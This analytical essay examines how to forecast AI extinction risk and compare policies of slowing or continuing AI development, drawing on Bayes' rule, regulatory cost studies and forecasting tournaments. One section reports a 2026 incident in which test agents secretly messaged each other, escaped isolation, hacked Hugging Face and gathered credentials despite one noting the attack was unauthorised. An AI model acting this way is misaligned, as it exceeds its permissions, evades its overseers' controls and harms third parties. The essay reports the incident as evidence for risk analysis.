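A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

To estimate a probability by counting, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

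Theory does work for estimating the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. But the risk from AI depends on research and politics, and nobody has a tested model of those.

The remaining evidence is forecasters' judgement, and their judgements differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, put it at 0.38 percent. We can't use past scores to decide whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never answers below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate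 that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to the risk with policies that would do some good even if it were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. Their *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) again argues for making society more resilient instead of imposing extraordinary restrictions.

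### The same doubt applies to both sides

Forecasters who defend these numbers reply that a government can't avoid forecasting. A minister who decides that extinction is too unlikely to plan for has also estimated its probability, but in words nobody can check. "Very unlikely" may mean 1 in 10 to one official and 1 in 10,000 to another. Governments already have to judge other dangers with almost no precedent, such as the chance that a war will turn nuclear.

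Numbers can also make it easier to see a change in risk than words do. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Their success suggests that numbers can be useful for events with few close precedents. But these forecasters could watch an army gather on a border and soon found out whether they were right, so their success doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1 percent risk of extinction from a 0.01 percent one.

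The objection also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate such risks. The reader agreed that a policy should do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought it should also do good if the risk is high. Another reader complained that the potentially enormous costs of restricting AI had been left out.

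Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Many people accept that principle, and it may be a good reason for governments to leave AI companies alone until someone makes a strong case for restricting them. But a rule about who has to justify a policy is not evidence that restrictions would raise the risk, and those who warn that a slowdown would end in disaster have to supply some.

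A third reader, who put the risk of extinction from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, asked what governments should do if they learned that aliens would arrive in 20 years and knew nothing else about them. No past case or tested theory would give the probability of a disaster, but governments would be foolish not to prepare. This seems right, though the example doesn't show which preparations would help.

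The objection is strongest against a single probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of how AI will perform on specified tasks or affect the economy, because such events are neither unique nor rare. Some steps in the two chains are of this kind. For example, companies' strong incentives to build AI agents had to be forecast in 2021 but can be observed today. Other steps, such as what a Chinese government would do with a large military advantage, are nearly as hard to estimate as before.

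### How far evidence should move an estimate

Evidence rarely proves or refutes a step, but it can make the step more or less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 10 percent is written as 1 to 9.

New odds = old odds × P(evidence|claim true) / P(evidence|claim false)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst gives a 10 percent probability to the claim that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without American models to copy. A Chinese company then publishes a training method that no American company seems to have. The analyst thinks this was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent.

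The analyst still thinks the claim is probably false. A colleague who began at 50 percent and accepted the same ratio would now be at 75 percent. Even though they agree about what the new method showed, they would still disagree about how likely the claim is.

If the evidence was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind, however dramatic the evidence is. Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the analyst reads about the same method in a second newspaper and multiplies by three again, the odds become 9 to 9, and the probability rises to 50 percent for no good reason.

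### Which past cases to count

A base rate is often the best place to start when setting the old odds, but it depends on the reference class. In 2015, forecasters had to predict whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had ever done. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology quotes Tetlock, who pointed out that forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, countries that withdrew from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. These classes may give different rates.

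For AI, the choice of historical case can reverse the answer. Step 5 of the chain against slowing is that China would use a large military advantage to dictate American policy. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union still installed communist governments across eastern Europe. In the late 19th century, European armies with far better weapons conquered most of Africa. A person who warns against slowing may think of Africa first, while an opponent may think of 1945. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons if China led in AI, so the Soviet case looks closer, unless AI could make those weapons useless, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

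Even thousands of well-recorded cases can be of little use if the disaster is far larger than any of them. In a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, the death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. When titotal extended that pattern to the death of everyone on Earth, the result was a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would wipe out humanity in the next 50 years.

titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The pattern held over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation stretched it ten million times further. If the line curved downwards very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times smaller. The slope had also changed a good deal during the 50 years. The same exercise for AI would be worse, because AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorists have, and the systems that caused them are not the ones people are worried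 about.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

People who want AI regulated can point out that regulation often costs less than predicted. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared official forecasts of the cost of 28 rules with later studies of the actual cost. Most of the rules dealt with pollution or workplace safety in the United States. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

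*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of this kind. The table shows Harrington and colleagues' result beside results from three of the other surveys.

| Whose forecasts | Rules | Too high | Too low | Roughly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, mostly American (Harrington and colleagues) | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| US agencies (Office of Management and Budget) | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
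| British government | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Affected industries | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In 11 of the 12 industry cases, the forecast was more than double the later figure, which is a good reason to discount AI companies' estimates of what a rule would cost them.

The evidence about government forecasts is weaker than it looks. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of their study, describes how they asked more than 50 experts for examples of rules and kept those that had both an official forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They could not find a detailed later study for several of the rules that experts recommended. The earlier version covered 25 rules, with 12 forecasts too high and 6 too low. A few changes to the sample and its classification halved the number of underestimates in the later version. The Office of Management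 and Budget took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so the first two rows of the table partly count the same evidence twice.

Simpson also shows that most forecasts can turn out too high even if they are right on average. Suppose each of many rules has an 80 percent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $300 million. An unbiased forecast for each rule would be the average cost, $100 million. About four in five rules will then cost half as much as predicted, and the average ratio of predicted to actual cost will be about 1.7. When Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and later estimates with a method that allows for this, he found no clear evidence of bias. He was more worried about how inaccurate the forecasts were.

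In that example, the fifth rule accounts for most of the total cost. Someone who warns against slowing AI could accept that most regulation is cheaper than predicted and still argue that a limit on AI would be the rare, very expensive kind.

According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies also didn't normally count slower innovation or discouraged investment in these studies, largely because they had no credible way to estimate them. Those are the costs that matter most to that warning, so the studies provide almost no evidence about step 3 of the chain, that China takes the lead while American companies are held back.

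The findings on pollution rules do bear on step 1, that the law slows the best American companies. Those rules often cost less in total than expected because they reduced pollution less than expected. Some companies didn't fully comply, and some forecasters had misjudged how much pollution there would be without the rule. An American limit on AI might likewise slow companies less than Congress intended. It would then do less harm to the American lead, but also less for safety.

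*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) looked at 28 studies of 13 American environmental rules. The most common causes of error were wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rule and too little allowance for new technology. Wrong assumptions about what would happen without a rule may be a worse problem for AI. As a reader of AI Snake Oil pointed out, companies try to make their systems controllable even when no law requires it, because customers want products that follow instructions. It is hard to say how much of that work would happen without a law.

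Large public projects are a reference class that gives the opposite result, because they often cost more than their planners predicted. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail systems in eight American cities, where officials had overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. A domestic speed limit resembles a pollution rule, since the government tells companies what to do and they pay for it. A treaty would also resemble a public project, since governments would have to run inspections and build a system to track chips. Its supporters should therefore expect their own estimates of its cost to be too low.

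### Alarms later called false

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated can cite earlier alarms that came to nothing. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 health and environmental alarms that critics had called false. They concluded that only four were clear cases of a government acting against a danger that turned out not to exist. These included the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin. In many of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or no government had acted on the alarm.

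The critics had therefore chosen most of their examples badly. But 4 in 88 is not a reliable estimate of how often alarms are false, because the sample contains only alarms that somebody had called false. It leaves out warnings that everyone accepts and scares that everyone has forgotten. The reviewers also had to judge which disputes were still open, and a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have reached a different count.

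Much of the agency's report describes real dangers, such as leaded petrol, that governments were slow to act on. These cases show that an early warning can be right while the evidence is still incomplete, but not how often this happens, because the editors picked them for their lessons about neglected warnings.

Neither record can settle a claim about catastrophe. None of the 28 rules gave a rival power control over the United States, but even if one rule in 20 did that, a sample of 28 would have a 24 percent chance of including no such case. The 88 alarms can't include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to review it. AI also differs from a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide because it might learn to get past the controls on it. And restricting AI might give a rival country a military advantage, which cleaning up power stations did not.

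### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The best recent evidence for the warning against continuing is the July 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test.

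An independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to how it had trained and tested the models. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed during the incident were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and continued anyway.

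None of this improved their results. Many agents already had the answer the test required but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

The first unauthorised message was dated 12 May. One team at OpenAI saw signs of the activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. The company uncovered the full attack only after an alert on 19 July.

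The incident is direct evidence for part of Carlsmith's fourth step, in which AI systems gain power in ways nobody intended. The agents accessed computers they had no permission to use, and nobody had told them to. The step also requires more than $1 trillion of damage, but the damage here was minimal.

Amodei infers that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. For that to happen, capabilities first have to keep rising, which people on both sides expect. Second, the faults have to persist as the models improve. Amodei notes that similar but less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, so the problem isn't limited to one training run at OpenAI. Third, companies have to keep running agents behind controls that the agents can defeat. OpenAI has since restricted internet access further, isolated its test systems better and put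 more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. We can't tell from the incident whether these measures will work against stronger models.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They point out that the public learned of the problem while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This fits their view that dangers from AI will appear gradually and leave time to respond. But they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

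The incident should therefore have changed some estimates much more than others. Suppose that in June someone gave a 20 percent probability to each of two claims: that a leading company would run dangerous agents without adequate controls, and that nobody will be able to contain a much more capable swarm. The incident might be six times as likely if the first claim is true as if it is false, which would raise that claim's probability to 60 percent. The second claim's probability should change less, because we would expect small escapes before any large one, whether or not people can learn to contain the large one. If the incident was only 1.25 times as likely under the second claim, that claim's probability would rise to about 24 percent.

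These ratios are guesses, and Amodei might choose a higher one for the second claim. But people who treat the incident as near-proof of a coming catastrophe are probably applying the first claim's ratio to the second, and people who dismiss it because Hugging Face survived are ignoring the first claim. Testing stronger agents against the new controls and letting outsiders report the results would give better evidence about containment.

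### How far China is behind

The warning against slowing depends heavily on whether China would take the lead if American companies were held back for three years. Companies need computing power to train models and to run large numbers of agents, and the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. If the restrictions leave Chinese companies with much less computing power than American ones, step 3 is less likely.

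A check of this should compare the two countries' total computing power, since a single large data centre is a poor guide to the rest. The gap may also change during a three-year limit if Chinese chipmakers expand production or Washington relaxes its controls.

Despite the restrictions, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. One explanation is that Chinese researchers may get more out of each chip, in which case they might well overtake American companies that a law was holding back. Another is that they may save computing power by copying American models, in which case a slower American industry would leave them less to copy. The small gap is about equally likely under either explanation, so we can't tell from the gap alone which is right.

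More specific evidence could show whether Chinese companies are mainly copying American ones or doing original work. If they are mainly copying, their models should be weakest at tasks that American models have only recently become able to do, and their progress should slow when American companies withhold models. If they are doing original work, their models should sometimes gain a new ability first. An analyst could look for these signs before any law passed.

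### Whether companies left California

Some opponents of regulation also predict that strict rules would drive AI companies away. California's SB 53 is a small test of that prediction. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have their headquarters in the state.

The companies' decision to stay in California after SB 53 is only weak evidence against the prediction that a strict limit on AI development would make them leave. SB 53 requires documents and reports from companies but doesn't limit how fast they may improve their models. Moving would be expensive, and California would remain an important market, so the companies would probably have stayed under such a light law whether or not a strict limit would make them leave. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.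 If they had left over SB 53, that would have been strong evidence that a stricter law would drive them out too.

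## Getting conditional forecasts from both sides

Most of the steps in both chains remain uncertain even with evidence from events like the Hugging Face attack and laws like SB 53, so an assessor still has to rely partly on people's judgement. Campaigners usually give a numerical forecast only for the policy they oppose, but a government comparing two policies needs forecasts for both from the same people.

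### Why each side has to answer both questions

Suppose an organiser asks both camps how likely it is that either disaster (loss of control or domination by a rival) will begin by the end of 2035. The answers in this example are invented.

| | Companies set their own pace | The United States slows alone |
|---|---|---|
| People who warn against continuing | 20% | 14% |
| People who warn against slowing | 4% | 9% |

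If the organiser asks each camp only about the policy it fears, the answers are a 20 percent risk from continuing and a 9 percent risk from slowing. Comparing those answers suggests that slowing would more than halve the risk, which nobody in either camp believes. People who warn against continuing think slowing would cut the risk by 6 points, and people who warn against slowing think it would add 5.

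The full table also shows that the camps disagree much more about continuing (16 points) than about slowing (5 points). People who favour slowing think slowing is more dangerous than its opponents do, because they expect AI to be dangerous under any policy. An opponent who quoted their 14 percent estimate for slowing as an argument against it would be leaving out their 20 percent estimate for continuing.

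Published surveys can have the same gap. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These figures fill in only one column of the table, so even if the experts are right, a government can't tell from them whether another policy would be safer.

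### A procedure for asking

1. Recruit people who warn against continuing, people who warn against slowing, and skilled generalists who have no stake in the dispute.
2. Ask everyone how likely each disaster is under each policy, in words that make clear that someone imposes the policy.
3. Collect the answers privately, before anyone hears anyone else's. Ask for a range as well as a best guess.
4. Have people exchange reasons. Each of them should summarise an opponent's argument until the opponent accepts the summary.
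5. Ask the same questions again, and ask anyone whose answer has changed what changed it.
6. Publish the spread of answers in each group as well as the median, and say how many people think each policy is safer.

Generalists and specialists are both worth recruiting. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It is easier to go wrong in choosing the camps, because someone who thinks AI is harmless doesn't necessarily think a slowdown is dangerous. An organiser who only recruits people with high and low estimates of AI risk may end up with nobody who can explain how China would use a lead.

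The ranges in step 3 matter because people are unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts from AI experts who answer regular surveys. Roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Publishing only the best guesses would have hidden about half of the uncertainty.

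Medians can also give the wrong answer about which policy people prefer. Suppose three forecasters give these risks:

| Forecaster | Continuing | Slowing | Effect of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| Ben | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Cat | 30% | 8% | −22 points |
| Median of the column | 10% | 8% | +2 points |

The median risk is 2 points lower with slowing, but two of the three forecasters think slowing would raise the risk. The average effect is a reduction of almost 6 points because Cat expects a very large reduction. A reader who saw only one of these summaries would miss the main fact, that Cat disagrees with the other two about whether slowing raises or lowers the risk.

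### What forecasters have said about AI policies

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Around 20 AI experts, policy experts and forecasters with good records took part. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030, and mixed teams forecast how American policies and agreements between AI companies might affect the outcome.

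Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience". For example, the median probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was either 51 or 68 percent, depending on policies about AI hardware. One person could produce a gap that large by changing their answer. If six people answer 20, 35, 48, 54, 82 and 90 percent, the median is 51. If the person at 48 moves to 85, it becomes 68. The question also doesn't cover the risk of catastrophe, so a forecaster would still have to judge whether more competitors make a disaster more likely.

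In one team's scenario for a lasting pause, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty. China is at least five years behind and complies in return for access to computing power. If forecasters gave a low risk for that world, we would learn little about the risk of a slowdown in 2027, because the scenario leaves out the close rival that makes people afraid of slowing down.

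The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, ran a larger study of biological risk, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Some questions assumed that AI had gained a dangerous ability, and some added safeguards. The table shows the median expert's answers.

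| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert predicted that they would undo about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

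This design is a good model for questions about slowing down AI. In the last two rows, forecasters assume the same dangerous ability, so they have less reason to treat the safeguards as a sign that AI has become dangerous. An organiser could likewise ask people to assume that AI can already do most AI research, and then estimate the risk with and without an American speed limit.

The condition in a forecast can also be met sooner than the forecasters expect. The median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most participants expected this after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. Experts who stood by their conditional forecast then had to raise their estimate of the actual risk fivefold.

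A later study tested how forecasters respond to new evidence and to one another's answers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to carry out laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent.

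Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together. The trial may have persuaded the forecasters, or they may have moved towards the other forecasts they saw. The study can't separate these explanations. To do that, an organiser would have to ask for new estimates after showing forecasters the result and again after showing them each other's forecasts.

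The experts' panel that Murphy and colleagues analysed gives more recent figures on AI as a whole. Its ninth survey ran in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of one related to AI:

| Deadline | If AI progresses slowly up to 2030 | If it progresses rapidly |
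|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The survey asked about the speed of progress, whatever the cause. Progress can be slow because research turns out to be hard, investors leave or a treaty works, and the danger from a rival would be different in each case. The last row therefore doesn't show that a policy of slowing down would cut the risk by 8 points. Nor would a rival that dominated the United States without killing anyone count as a catastrophe here.

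The same survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast doesn't cover whether a restriction would help. The panel could test both warnings much more directly by asking its members to estimate the risk of each disaster under the present rules, under an American speed limit and under a verified treaty.

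### How informative a warning sign is

The two sides may not know who was right until 2100, but they can look for an earlier event that would change their estimates. A question's value of information is how much learning its answer is expected to change a forecast on another question.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of a warning sign appearing by 2030 at 20 percent. The forecaster would put the risk at 30 percent if the sign appeared and 5 percent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. If they weren't, the forecaster would have to change at least one of them. Learning whether the sign has appeared would have a 20 percent chance of raising the estimate by 20 points and an 80 percent chance of lowering it by 5 points, so the average size of the change would be 8 points.

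Counting in percentage points makes questions about small risks look worthless. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the risk, but it is far smaller in points than an increase from 15 to 18 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses a logarithmic measure. Its published examples match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, entropy is

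H(p) = −p × log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p).

It is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest when p is 0.5. If U is the disaster and C is the warning sign, the value of information is

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

In the example, this is 0.1412 − (0.2 × 0.2653 + 0.8 × 0.0862), or about 0.019. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.1412 of the uncertainty, so the warning sign is worth 13.6 percent of the maximum.

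A more frightening sign can be worth much less if it is unlikely to appear. Suppose another event would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 10 to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening. It is worth about 2.4 percent of the maximum, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn that it hasn't happened, which lowers the estimate only to 9.5 percent.

### Interviews that produce better questions

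For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find informative signs. In about an hour, each person estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 and usually described a path towards it. They picked events along the path that seemed at least 10 percent likely given the earlier ones, and said how each would change their estimate. Anyone who supplied one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

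McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with definite rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what the risk of extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

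The best question, worth 6.3 percent of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective. The second best, worth 3.6 percent, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do things such as freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5 percent of voters out of a national election. The best of the popular questions was worth only 0.28 percent.

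The "nine times" figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to predict extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, they sometimes had to answer in a minute or less, and all of them were fairly sceptical about extinction. The experts who suggested the questions were mostly worried about extinction, and they tended to care more about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Still, the study shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter, and that an hour with an expert can produce better ones. Writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and the researchers suggest writing one or two per interview in future.

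All these questions are about extinction caused by AI. To assess the warning against slowing AI development, an organiser would have to interview people who know about Chinese companies, chips and armies, and ask what would change their estimate of how likely a rival is to dictate American policy.

To help a government choose, the answer to a question must also change the risk by different amounts under the two policies. Suppose a sign would raise the risk from 10 to 30 percent if companies set their own pace, and from 8 to 28 percent under a speed limit. The government would learn a lot about the danger from seeing the sign, but the limit would lower the risk by 2 percentage points whether or not the sign appeared. Forecasters should therefore estimate how much each sign would change the risk under both policies.

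### Two months of organised disagreement

A question that is informative to one person won't necessarily bring two people closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They looked for informative questions, then calculated whether the answers would narrow or widen the disagreement.

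The study lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

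Participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which in this study meant short-term questions whose answers would be expected to change a group's estimate of the risk the most. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising questions and spent about an hour on each of four.

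All this work barely changed the main estimates, which were of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, so the debate itself may have caused only part of the change in the medians.

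The researchers considered four reasons why the groups might disagree.

| Possible reason | Finding |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or understood them. | Moderate evidence against this. Each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030. | This explained little of the disagreement. |
| They expected different things to happen in the longer run. | Substantial evidence for this. The groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years than about this century. |
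| They had different views of the world in general. | This often seemed to matter. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. |

Participants also gave estimates assuming that governments would enforce an international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030. The median estimates form a two-by-two table.

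| Risk of existential catastrophe | With the pause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 9% | 21.75% |
| Sceptical | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Neither group's median was higher with a pause. But Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated such events partly as signs of what else had happened, and a world that can enforce a pause may be safer for other reasons. They also calculated the figures without a pause from the other answers instead of asking for them. The study doesn't test the warning against slowing, because it didn't recruit people who hold that view, its pause applied to every country, and it didn't count domination by a rival as a catastrophe.

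### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then known as ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. In the Hugging Face attack, agents acquired access they weren't supposed to have, but a "yes" also requires that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

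Rosenberg and colleagues looked at all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic (called Blake) put the risk at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant (Yael) put it at 22.9 percent.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. To weight these, the researchers combined the two people's chances of a "yes" into 22 percent. They report an expected gap of 21.5 points, 1.2 points (about 5 percent) less than before. A plain weighted average gives about 21.7, a reduction of roughly one point. The slightly larger reduction they report seems to come from their logarithmic measure.

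The two people's answers explain why this number is small. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's estimate should still be 22.9 on average after the answer is known, because someone whose probabilities are consistent can't expect to become less worried. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does. A question can close a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about the answer and at least one of them would change their estimate a lot after learning it.

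Suppose Yael had named a sign with an 80 percent chance of appearing, and had put the risk at 28 percent if it appeared and 2.5 percent if it didn't. If Blake gave the sign a 5 percent chance and wouldn't change forecasts because of it, the same method would weight a "yes" at about 31 percent. The expected gap between their forecasts would then fall from 22.7 to about 10 percentage points. A crux that good is possible in principle, but nobody in the study found one for the median pair.

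Some questions would even widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent but would lower it to 15 if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Riley gave this a 20 percent chance. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was almost zero and wouldn't change, gave it a 1 percent chance. Because Claire thinks the reassuring news is so unlikely, their expected gap grows from 30 to about 33 points. The question about a pause and one about a package of AI policies also slightly widened the median pair's gap. Adopting a policy would therefore probably widen the disagreement rather than settle it.

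### Poor questions or a deeper disagreement

Some of the questions were certainly poor. Both groups cared whether AI systems would seek power and resources as a step towards other goals, but a question asking for four peer-reviewed examples of this had no informational value for the median person in either group. One participant said that such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that the answer would depend entirely on who judged them. The METR question, which addressed a similar fear, was much more informative.

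Even that question was ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what evading shutdown meant. An AI system might pay several cloud companies to run copies of itself, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. People who imagine different versions may give different answers even if they agree about AI.

The study's design also limited how much any single question could change people's forecasts. It had no forecasts for several surprising events happening together, which might change people's estimates much more than one would. And the catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after 2030. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't, without contradiction, expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent. So the effect was small partly because people started out nearly certain that the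 catastrophe wouldn't happen.

Better wording would probably not have been enough. The groups' largest disagreement about the near future was over whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80 percent chance and the median sceptic 10 percent. But learning the answer would not have changed either one's estimate of existential risk. The groups disagreed about plenty of events they could check, but their risk estimates didn't depend on those events.

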